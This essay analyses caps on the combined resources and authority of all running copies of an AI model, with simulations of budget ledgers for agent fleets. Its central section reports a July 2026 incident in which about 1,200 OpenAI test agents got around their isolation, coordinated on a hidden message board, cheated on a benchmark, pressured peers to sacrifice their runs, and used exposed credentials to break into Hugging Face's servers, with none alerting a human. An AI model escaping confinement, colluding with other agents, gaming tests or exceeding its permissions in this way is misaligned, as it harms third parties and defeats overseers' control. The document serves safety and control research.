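# Caps on the total authority and resources of all running copies of an AI model

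## What a cap on a whole deployment would count

A deployment-wide cap limits what all the running copies of an AI model, taken together, may use, spend, control or do. Most limits on AI systems apply to one copy, one session or one customer's account, so they don't limit what all the copies do in total. This mattered little when models only answered questions, but it matters more now that companies run the same model as thousands or millions of agents that write code, place orders and operate other people's systems.

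Older institutions have controls for a similar problem. A bank caps the position of a whole trading desk as well as the size of each trade, and a cloud company sets a quota on everything a customer runs. For AI, nobody appears to have published a proposal for one cap on everything a single model does. The nearest proposals cap the total for one organisation, project or account, and applying them to a whole model requires further decisions about what to count.

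### Models, instances, agents and principals

A *model* is a trained AI system, identified by its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a model by itself as mapping a prompt to a response and keeping no memory of the exchange. Many computers can load the same weights at once, and each can handle many tasks.

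An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on its own task with its own context (the text it has received and produced so far). *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the software and model combined with a unique state, memory and history of interactions. Under this definition, two instances that run the same software on the same model differ only in their state, memory and history.

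An *agent* is an instance connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Foster defines an agent by a persistent loop in which it observes, reasons, acts and observes again. Unlike an ordinary program, whose steps are written in advance, an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can calculate beforehand what it will consume. Foster lists runaway consumption among the recurring failures of agents in use and wants resource budgets to become a basic concept for agents.

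An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. A popular model has many principals at once, most of them strangers to each other. The model's *footprint* is everything its instances use, spend, control and do, across all of these principals. An ordinary budget covers only one principal's account, whereas a deployment-wide cap would apply across all of them.

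### Why a limit on each agent leaves the total free

Suppose N agents are running and each may use at most b of something in a day. Call the amount that agent i uses uᵢ. Then

uᵢ ≤ b for every agent, so Σ uᵢ ≤ N × b.

If each of N agents has a limit of b, the only ceiling on their total is N × b. The per-agent limit doesn't restrict N, so each new agent raises the ceiling by b. In most deployments, customers can start agents freely, agents can start sub-agents, and only the available hardware and the cost of running them limit how many there are.

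Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a limit on how often it could order. Each order could be as large as $50,000, so one maximum order from every agent would commit $2.5 million. Their company tolerated $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. A supplier's price alert then gave all fifty a good reason to buy at the same time. In all 300 runs, every purchase passed its own check, but the fleet *overdrew*, meaning that it exceeded the shared limit although each action was permitted. Exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, even after subtracting the amount the company could expect to recover, roughly three quarters of each purchase's value.

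With ten agents the same rules were safe. With two hundred, exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and with a thousand, 48 times. Exposure grows linearly, with each agent adding a little under 5% of the tolerance, so on average the company reaches its limit at about twenty-one agents. The multiples depend on invented prices and probabilities and don't indicate the size of real losses. The linear growth is simple arithmetic and would hold under other parameters as long as the agents kept buying at the same rate.

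An obvious fix is to set each agent's limit, b, to B/N, where B is the total the company will accept. Fifty agents would get $5,000 each. But the median purchase in Mohammadi's simulation is about $15,000, so most ordinary orders would fail while idle agents' allowances sat unused. The operator would also have to lower the limit whenever somebody started another agent, which requires a current count of agents and the power to change every agent's limit. An operator that can do this might as well keep a *ledger*, a running account of how much of the shared budget the agents have reserved and used, and check each request against it.

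### How large N can be

Outside estimates start from hardware or from the volume of text that models produce. The most direct estimate for a single developer comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, gives a figure of about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The unit is a human-equivalent worker. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day at the time. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so the models' daily output equaled that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the estimate falls to between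 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods.

A cap would need a count of instances, which can be roughly estimated from token output. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second each. If each instance ran at exactly that speed, OpenAI would have had about 6 million instances producing text at any moment. This estimate combines two sources that were not meant to be used together, and it leaves out instances that are open but idle, such as an agent waiting for a program to finish.

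Capacity has grown a good deal since. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a common measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip), more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind could use about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The number of agents that hardware can run is rising faster than raw computing power. Inference capacity grew 4.6 times in one year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

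Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many chips factories across the industry could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The number of instances that a fixed amount of hardware can run can therefore vary several-fold with the choice of model.

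A count of copies also leaves out their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is much more speculative than the estimates above, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. A rule that allowed "one million instances" would treat those copies the same as a million slow ones.

### The case for capping the total

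One reason is that copies may act alike or act together. Copies of a model share their weights, so similar inputs tend to produce similar behaviour, and many copies may make the same mistake in the same hour. Mohammadi looked for this in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public test collections, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, the outside action an agent took depended largely on the task and little on which agent had it. In AgentDojo, agents with different jobs met the same malicious instruction planted in a shared resource. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action, and 48% did so for the least effective instruction.

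That is good evidence for capping a fleet whose agents see the same things. It is weaker evidence for setting the cap by model, because the comparison does not separate the effects of shared weights and a shared instruction. If agents built on a rival's model would have reacted to the price alert in the same way, a cap on one model would leave those agents out. Agents can also act together outside the tasks their operators gave them. OpenAI agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without human direction.

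The other reason is that nobody can yet verify a trained model's aims. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, but more than one aim can produce good scores, and no accepted method can identify the aim from the weights. Tests before release help, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that these tests miss behaviour that is too rare or too difficult to measure at that stage. They also consider it possible that agents will one day accumulate money on their own initiative.

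If a model has a bad aim, every copy has it, whereas most employees of a large company usually don't share one colleague's secret plan. A cap on the whole deployment limits the damage such a fault could do, even if nobody has found it. But the cap also stops useful work once the budget runs out, and it offers little protection against harms that need almost no money or computing power, such as leaking a password.

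### Drawing the boundary

For anything that adds up, a deployment-wide cap takes this form:

Σ uᵢ(W) ≤ B, summed over every instance i of model M.

Here W is a period of time, u is the amount used in some unit, and B is the total allowed. This cap extends Mohammadi's rule, which covers an agent, a workflow and the customer who owns them, to every customer of one model. Somebody has to specify each symbol, and M is harder to specify than it looks.

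| What counts as one model | What the total includes | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Every copy of one file | A slightly retrained copy gets a fresh budget |
| A version | Everything under one release name | The developer chooses the names, and each release starts from zero |
| A family of versions | Successive releases and different sizes | Models that behave differently compete for one budget |
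| A family and its fine-tuned copies | Also the copies that customers have trained further | Somebody must decide how much training makes a new model |
| Everything from one developer | All its models | Unrelated models share one budget, and copies run by outsiders may escape it |

Which row is right depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to guard against a fault common to all copies, it should include fine-tuned copies, since they inherit most of what the original learned and presumably many of its faults. If it is meant to make somebody answerable for the total, the developer is the simplest unit. Some developers already apply one shared quota to a family of models, though each quota covers only one customer.

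*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical agent whose weights, standing instructions and context change over its life, and suggests that it may remain the same agent throughout. A cap that covered only copies with identical weights would also be awkward here, because the agent would move to a new budget if its weights were updated in the middle of a job.

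**Whose use counts** matters because a cap on customers alone would miss the developer's own agents, which often have the closest access to its systems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, although much of the research half went to training and experiments rather than running agents. Some of the figures needed for a cap may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions on the company's systems, and how the company allocates its computing power. Hadfield and colleagues want developers to publish regular "model deployment cards", which could include each model's token use inside the company. These measures only report use and don't limit it, but a company would need such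 figures to enforce a cap on the total.

A cap needs a short **period** to stop a sudden burst and a long one to stop a slow campaign. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the budget refilled at the start of each of three windows, and a paced campaign got 72% of its value through. Money held, accounts opened and servers under an agent's control carry over from one period to the next, so a daily spending limit does not cap how much an agent accumulates over a year. Hadfield and colleagues find the same gap in the new payment protocols for agents, which standardise transactions but do not address the power agents build up.

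**The choice of unit** is a tradeoff between ease of measurement and relevance to harm. Developers already count tokens for billing, but token counts don't reliably track work or harm. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 can use anywhere from 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, and an agent can delete a database with a very short command. Counting actions is no better, because a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each count as one. Mohammadi would count each action by the loss that remains after refunds and repairs. This is closer to measuring harm, but someone has to decide how large a loss to assign to each action. Where losses have no common unit, as with money and exposed personal data, the cap becomes several sums, each with its own B.

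### Forks, clones and merges

Instances of an AI model are hard to count because software is easy to copy. When one instance branches into two with a shared past, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests treating them as separate, because they can behave independently. When two instances merge, the result is a new system.

Those rules are sensible for tracing who did what, but they open a loophole when applied to budgets. If each branch gets its own allowance, an agent that has spent its limit can fork and keep spending. A merged instance might also start with no recorded spending, unless a rule carries over what its parents spent.

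Names do not help much in counting running copies. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. A register of names would therefore show one agent when two are running. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system that can handle agents lasting 20 milliseconds as well as agents lasting 20 years. A census of the short-lived agents would be out of date by the time it was finished.

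*How to Count AIs* opens with an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network, and asks whether that is one agent or seventeen. It proposes to count agents by identifying coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concedes that these are very difficult to find in a swarm.

A cap on the total can mostly be applied without settling how many copies are running. If every request passes through a point that adds its use to the model's total, seventeen copies use up the same amount of the cap as one copy doing the same work. The number of copies still matters for per-agent limits, since each fork brings its own allowance, and for any cap on the number of instances. A cap on the total does require attributing each use to the right model. The *Zero-Trust* framework would help a little, since it gives each sub-agent its own identifier with a verifiable link to its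 parent. Attribution gets harder when models from several companies work on one task, and an outside service may see only the agent that placed the order.

### Authority does not add up

Computing power, money and numbers of actions can be added up across agents. Two agents that spend $10 each have spent $20. Permissions are harder to total because their effect depends on which other permissions the agents hold. If one agent can already read the customer files, giving a second agent the same permission doesn't let the two read anything more. But if one agent can read confidential files and another can send email outside the company, together they can leak the files, which neither could do alone.

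No sum captures this, so the rule has to concern combinations. Write Pᵢ for the set of permissions that agent i holds, and F for a combination that nobody should hold in full, such as {read customer files, send outside email}. Checking agents one at a time establishes that

F ⊄ Pᵢ for every agent i,

meaning that no single agent holds all of F. The rule a fleet needs is

F ⊄ ⋃ Pᵢ, taken over every agent i in the group G.

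Every agent can meet the per-agent condition while the group fails the group condition, just as every agent can stay within a limit of b while their total exceeds B. Organisations have long used *separation of duties*, a rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. This rule is hard to apply to agents because it is unclear what counts as a single party.

A workable G contains only the agents that can pass information or work to one another. If G included every instance of a popular model, the rule would forbid everything, because the instances across all customers together hold nearly every permission there is. Channels between agents are easy to overlook, since two agents with no direct connection can still leave notes for each other in a shared folder or on a public website. The combination rule therefore needs a current map of which agents can reach each other,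 which is probably harder to maintain than the complete meter that the additive cap needs.

An ordinary access check could not replace a budget or a combination rule, because it determines only whether an agent may take an action at all. A budget can block an action the agent is allowed to take because of what the other agents have already used, and a combination rule can block a permission that is harmless on its own because of the permissions the other agents already hold.

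### One company or many

When a developer keeps a model's weights private and serves the model itself, every request passes through machines that the developer runs or rents. These machines are an *enforcement point*, a place that requests must pass through and where somebody can refuse them. There the developer can, in principle, add up use across all its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the count has to stay accurate across many sites. Mohammadi warns that if two sites can each spend the same allowance, the budget only records the fleet's use and no longer controls it. A firm limit therefore requires the sites to coordinate before they approve any use that might exceed it, which takes time.

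Rival developers share no such point, so if K developers each cap their own models at B, the total across all of them can reach K × B, and a new entrant can add another B. The fifty purchasing agents posed the same problem. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, is harder still to cap because its developer never sees the requests and keeps no ledger of them. Anyone who wanted to limit such a model's footprint would have to do it through services the model depends on, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, the bank that moves the money or the website that receives the agent's order.

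## How 1,200 separately confined agents pooled their efforts in July 2026

A developer that runs its own model on its own machines has the best chance of controlling what all the copies do together. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026, when agents that it had confined separately found each other, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face. Each agent had its own budget and its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but the published accounts mention no limit on the group as a whole.

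The fullest study of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on the same day, 26 August, along with a longer technical report.

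### The test and the message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done that way, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Their budgets varied, and many ran for several days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It did not intend the agents to reach the internet or each other, but they all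 installed software through a shared internal service that did not isolate its users from each other.

Agents stuck on impossible tasks searched the service for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and began to leave notes. One of them posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

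On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials, together with flaws they discovered in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

### Who did what

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with exactly the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent its notes to the second, which took charge of the research.

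This second agent then sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often handed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

It also appointed some long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into experiments that might ruin those agents' own tasks. Some volunteers broke something their task depended on to see how the test system would respond, and several crashed. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had promised to run, another pressed it to go ahead, arguing that its task was already spoiled and the result would save hundreds of others. Even an agent with a very large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice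 rational," and agreed to end its run early.

The agents made up rules as they went along. They could call a hold, veto a plan or claim a job, and at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead.

### What pooling did to the budgets

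As far as the two investigations show, the budgets still limited each agent individually. Agents used up their budgets and planned for when they would run out. But their notes remained available afterward, so a project could continue after any one agent's budget was gone. OpenAI writes that the board let agents "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations".

Pooling also made leftover budget more useful. An agent with a spoiled task and a little time left could do almost nothing for itself, but it could run an experiment for the group. Some of these experiments were impossible for an agent working alone, because they could end the run of the agent that tried them, and another agent had to observe the result.

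The fifty purchasing agents in Mohammadi's simulation overdrew a limit that their company had set for all of them. OpenAI, by contrast, had already accepted the sum of its agents' individual budgets when it launched them, and they could have used that whole amount without exchanging a message. Communication didn't change the total, but it changed what the agents could do with it, a distinction that neither investigation draws. A cap on the agents' total computing power would therefore have had no effect unless OpenAI had set it below what it had already planned to use.

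Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several results which even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. In a footnote, they caution that they had no lone agent with a comparable budget to compare against, that the group never found the general-purpose cheat it was looking for, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Their case is strongest for the experiments that needed a surviving observer. The claim is plausible for the other results, but nobody has measured it.

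Per-agent budgets also had some effect. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board, presumably because they had more time to find it. Smaller budgets would probably have meant fewer participants and fewer long-lived organisers. Nobody outside the company can work out how much computing power the group pooled, because OpenAI had the investigators remove the budget sizes from their report.

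### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining and label each agent's motives, allowing more than one per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the automated scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

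If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents needed no orders because they had the same kind of problem and saw the same opportunity. A limit on how many agents one coordinator may direct would not have covered most of them.

Most agents already had the right flag by cheating, but they took an interest in the scorer because they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that it would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version did not. *Deviant Machines* (2026) gives both this explanation and Hugging Face's interpretation of the evidence, that the intruder had come for the reference solutions. The two are compatible, since most of the 100 agents showed both motives.

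Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### What the investigators could see

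The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period for them to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on its last week. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

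Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

By the end, the investigators' records were nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and could link 99 of them to an agent whose transcript they had. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well organised the agents were. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives and teamwork.

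### Would better isolation have been enough?

There is a good case that the incident supports stronger isolation more than it supports caps on total authority and resources. It happened inside one company's test environment. If the shared service had kept its users apart, each agent would have worked alone on the same budget, and preventing the pooling would not have required a cap on the total. OpenAI's remedies are largely stronger isolation, closer monitoring and further training. The test conditions also mattered. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

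Agents do not pool their work automatically, either. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) rebuilt simplified versions of the main steps with publicly available models. The models rarely asked other agents for help, but they asked much more often when told that they had been trained to collaborate. In a separate test of whether agents would share their findings, GLM 5.2 reasoned about its peers only 2% of the time, while the newer GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and then often shared its methods. The researchers expect models to consider their peers more often as developers train more of them to work in groups. They tested one real agent at a time among simulated ones, so the results show how willing agents are to cooperate but not what a group can achieve.

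Isolation failed repeatedly, however. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the shared service since May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased their message board, but by 8 July agents had found another way to set one up. They also passed some files through outside websites. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The agents in that test ran on a different internal model, so a cap tied to one set of weights would have counted them separately.

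Isolation is also harder to keep up outside a laboratory, because customers' agents often need shared folders and websites to do their jobs.

### Which cap would have stopped it sooner

A cap on the number of agents running at once would have made the group smaller but would not have prevented pooling, because agents launched later could still read what earlier ones had written. OpenAI would also have had to clear the shared storage between batches.

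The best candidate is a limit on the total amount that all the agents could write to the shared service. They were there to install software, so they were expected to write almost nothing else. In the board's first three hours, the 53 participants averaged about 22 messages each, or seven an hour, so the average participant would have stayed under a per-agent limit of ten an hour. The group could have exceeded a low limit on the total that same night, about two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A rule on permissions alone would have been difficult, since agents could post with the same minimal access they needed to install software.

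On 4 July, the combined traffic from agents had overwhelmed the service and taken it offline, an even earlier sign that nobody was limiting the total.

Such a cap would have had to refuse requests automatically, because what happened on 27 June suggests that an alert would not have been enough. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity that day, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The cap's counter would also have had to be kept where the agents could not reach it. They gained administrator control of the shared service in June and again on 13 July, so they might have been able to alter a counter stored there.

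A cap on contact with the outside world would have added little by itself, because OpenAI had already barred these agents from any such contact and they got around the controls meant to enforce that rule.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. This was the nearest thing to a test of a group-wide stop, and it happened by accident. By then, agents had been executing commands on Hugging Face's servers for about nine hours. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. The attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The sudden loss of so many agents probably explains much of that, though the group had also failed to find anything useful about the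 scorer.

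## A shared budget for actions that cannot be undone

A limit on how much OpenAI's agents could write to the shared service would have counted every message equally. That is good enough when agents have almost no reason to write anything. It works badly for purchasing or infrastructure agents, whose job is to act on the outside world, because their operator can undo some of those actions for free and others not at all. Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler propose an *irreversibility budget* for fleets of such agents. Each action uses up budget according to the loss likely to remain after refunds, repairs and cancellations, and the software that runs the agents blocks any action that would take the total past a limit.

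*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) traces the idea of a budget for risky access to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed that intelligence staff use up "risk tokens" to access secret documents. The designers of a later scheme found it hard to decide how much of a person's allowance each task should use, and wondered whether people would rush to use what they had left before it expired.

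*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the term "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Every action gets a score from 0 to 1, and an agent pauses for human approval when its scores add up to its budget. In Sahoo's written example, eight surveillance drones have budgets of 5.0 each, or 40.0 in total, but the group's budget is only 25.0. Mohammadi's version keeps the group budget and replaces the scores with estimates of loss.

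### Pricing an action

Suppose an agent places an order worth v, and its company can get back a fraction r of that by cancelling the order or returning the goods. The company then loses v(1 − r). Nobody knows r in advance, so the amount charged to the budget has to be based on a distribution of likely outcomes. Mohammadi charges a high quantile of the loss. The simulation uses the 95th percentile, which the actual loss exceeds only one time in twenty.

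The simulated orders recover 75% of their value on average, but one in twenty recovers less than about 48%. The charge is therefore

c = 0.52 × v.

A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the budget, which includes a safety margin above the average loss of $3,750. Other kinds of action have their own loss distributions, so a cancelled draft uses almost none of the budget and a signed long-term contract uses close to its full value. Operators would start from a cautious figure in each tool's specification, test it against past records and stress cases, and correct it with settlement receipts, which are the only evidence of how much money came back.

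An agent must not decide how much of the shared budget its own actions use. A planted instruction could lead it to label a non-refundable payment as refundable, and the ledger would then record too little use. In Mohammadi's design, trusted software between the agents and their tools determines the type of each action from the tool's identity, its signed specification and the format of the request. If the software can't identify the action, it assumes whichever possible type uses the most budget. Operators still have to trust whoever writes and audits the specifications.

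*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar pricing system in which the model can only propose actions and never holds a password for the database or the payment service. If the charge for an action fits the budget, the software issues a signed token for that one action. The token becomes invalid if the relevant facts have changed since the charge was quoted.

Parkinson and colleagues want agents to know how much privilege each option would use, so that the agents can choose one that uses less. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents would do so. A hijacked agent could use the same information to look for actions whose privilege use the operator had underestimated.

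### Reserve, confirm, cancel

Each agent works inside a workflow, and each workflow belongs to a customer. All three have a ledger with a budget, B, for a set period. Before an action goes ahead, the software checks that

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

holds in the agent's ledger, the workflow's ledger and the customer's ledger. If any of the three would go over, it refuses the action. Otherwise it *reserves* the charge in all three at once.

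If the supplier accepts the order, the software *confirms* it, and the charge moves from reserved to committed. If the order falls through, the software *cancels* the reservation and the budget becomes available again. A successful refund also frees budget. The software must check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, or two agents could each see $8,000 left and each spend $7,800. It must count a repeated confirmation only once, because computers often resend a message when they get no reply. The ledger must also preserve its record of reservations through a crash.

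If the company with the fifty purchasing agents sets its budget equal to its $250,000 tolerance, and every $15,000 order uses $7,800 of that budget, then 32 orders fit, since 32 × $7,800 = $249,600. The software would refuse the thirty-third, even though it is well under the $50,000 limit per order and the agent placing it may not have bought anything that day.

A person can still approve the thirty-third order. Mohammadi would charge it to a separate allowance for exceptions, so that the company's records show that a person chose to accept the extra risk. The allowance needs its own limit, because otherwise a flood of requests for approval would let the copies get around the budget.

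In a test on a single machine, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second. The test ran entirely in memory, so it measured only the arithmetic. A real ledger would also have to write a permanent record of each charge and, if it ran at several sites, keep their records in agreement.

### What the simulation found

The simulated day lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing an order on an ordinary step. The chance rises to 1 in 20 for fifty steps after the price alert. The whole fleet should therefore propose about 24 orders on ordinary steps and about 125 during the burst.

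With the shared budget, the fleet overdrew in none of the 300 runs, and the loss averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, compared with 2.4 times with only per-agent limits. The 0.48 figure follows directly from the price. A full ledger holds about $480,000 of orders, and the company loses a quarter of their value on average, which is $120,000, or 48% of the $250,000 tolerance.

The loss stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size, including a thousand agents, where per-agent limits allowed a loss of 48 times the tolerance. But the ledger allows only about thirty orders, however many agents there are. Under the simulation's settings, a thousand agents would propose roughly 3,000 orders in a day, so the software would refuse about 99% of them, a figure Mohammadi does not report. A company with that many agents would have to accept more risk or run fewer of them.

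Under the shared budget, splitting up a large transaction did not help an attacker much. In one test, colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass each agent's own limit. Per-agent limits let all of it through, and exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the agents divided the money, because thirty orders of $500 use as much of the budget as one of $15,000. But that $459,000 used up about $239,000, nearly the whole budget, and left almost nothing for honest agents. When Mohammadi also capped each participant at 5% of the budget, the attackers moved only $200,000.

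A common alternative is a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach a threshold. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends circuit breakers, rate limits and capped budgets for agents that manage cloud systems, but reports no measurements. In Mohammadi's simulation, a breaker that detected losses instantly stopped the fleet when losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of fifty steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with no breaker, because the burst was over before the breaker stopped the fleet. The delayed version is more realistic, because companies often learn how much they can recover only days or weeks after a purchase.

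### The cost in refused work

With the budget set equal to the tolerance, the software approved every routine order before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Once the budget ran out, ordinary purchases also stopped until the next period. Letting a person approve up to fifty exceptions per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure.

Doubling the budget let more of the burst through, but the fleet then overdrew in 33% of runs. Halving the budget still left room for 93% of routine orders. In this simulation, a tight budget had little effect on routine orders but blocked many of the orders that all the agents wanted to place at once. Those orders may matter most, since the alert gave the agents a good reason to buy. Mohammadi counts the refused orders but not what the company would lose by paying a higher price later.

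Chen's simulation of customer-service agents, which handle refunds, coupons and account changes, does penalize wrongly refusing a legitimate request. An action that would exceed the budget becomes a safer one, such as a draft refund that a person must approve. The table shows how much of the agents' authority each budget released, with riskier actions counting for more.

| Budget (Chen's units) | Authority released | Average loss |
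|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A simple cap on the size of each action released 75% of the agents' authority and lost $287. The priced budget released slightly more and lost about half as much. The test used only five scripted scenarios. Its penalty for refusing customers also seems to have been light, since the tightest budget in the table blocked most of the agents' authority and still had the smallest loss.

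Mohammadi's results similarly support pricing actions over counting them all at face value. When the workload mixed refundable and final purchases, agents using the priced ledger completed 1.8 times as much business by value as they did under a cap that counted every purchase in full. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the purchases were nearly alike, so a company whose agents do one kind of thing would gain little from the added complexity.

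### When the price is wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the budget. Real losses can still exceed it if the charges are set too low. In Mohammadi's simulation, the charges came from the same distribution as the losses, so the absence of overdraws in 300 runs shows that the accounting works when the charges are already well matched to the losses.

Mohammadi tested what happens when the charges are set wrong. With charges at half the correct level, the fleet overdrew the budget in 32% of runs. Half the correct charge is 26% of an order's value, which is almost exactly the average loss, so an operator who charged the average loss for each action would make this mistake and would not see it in the ledger. With charges at four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went through, but an operator would notice that within hours.

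False labels did more damage. When colluding agents succeeded in labeling final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the fleet overdrew in 77% of runs. The software is supposed to prevent this by identifying actions itself, so the result shows how much damage one wrong entry in its list of action types could do.

The hardest case is an event that raises many losses at once. If every buyer tries to cancel with the same supplier in the same week, the supplier may refuse them all. Mohammadi simulated a burst in which the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%, and the fleet overdrew its budget in 59% of runs while the ledger showed it within the limit. If all 32 orders in the worked example recovered only 25%, the company would lose $360,000, or 1.44 times its tolerance. Orders from before the burst presumably recovered as usual, which would explain why some runs stayed within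 the limit. A full ledger exceeds the tolerance once about 54% of its value is in orders that recover only 25%.

The charges failed to cover the loss because the trigger made the whole distribution of recoveries worse, as well as making them correlated. Mohammadi describes this as a problem of correlation, but correlation alone would not have caused it. If all 32 orders had recovered exactly the same fraction, drawn from the ordinary distribution, the charges would still have covered the loss 95% of the time, because each order pays in advance for its own bad outcome. An operator needs to know how bad recovery gets in a crisis, but a record of normal trading contains very little about that, since an ordinary order recovers 25% or less only about once in 750 times.

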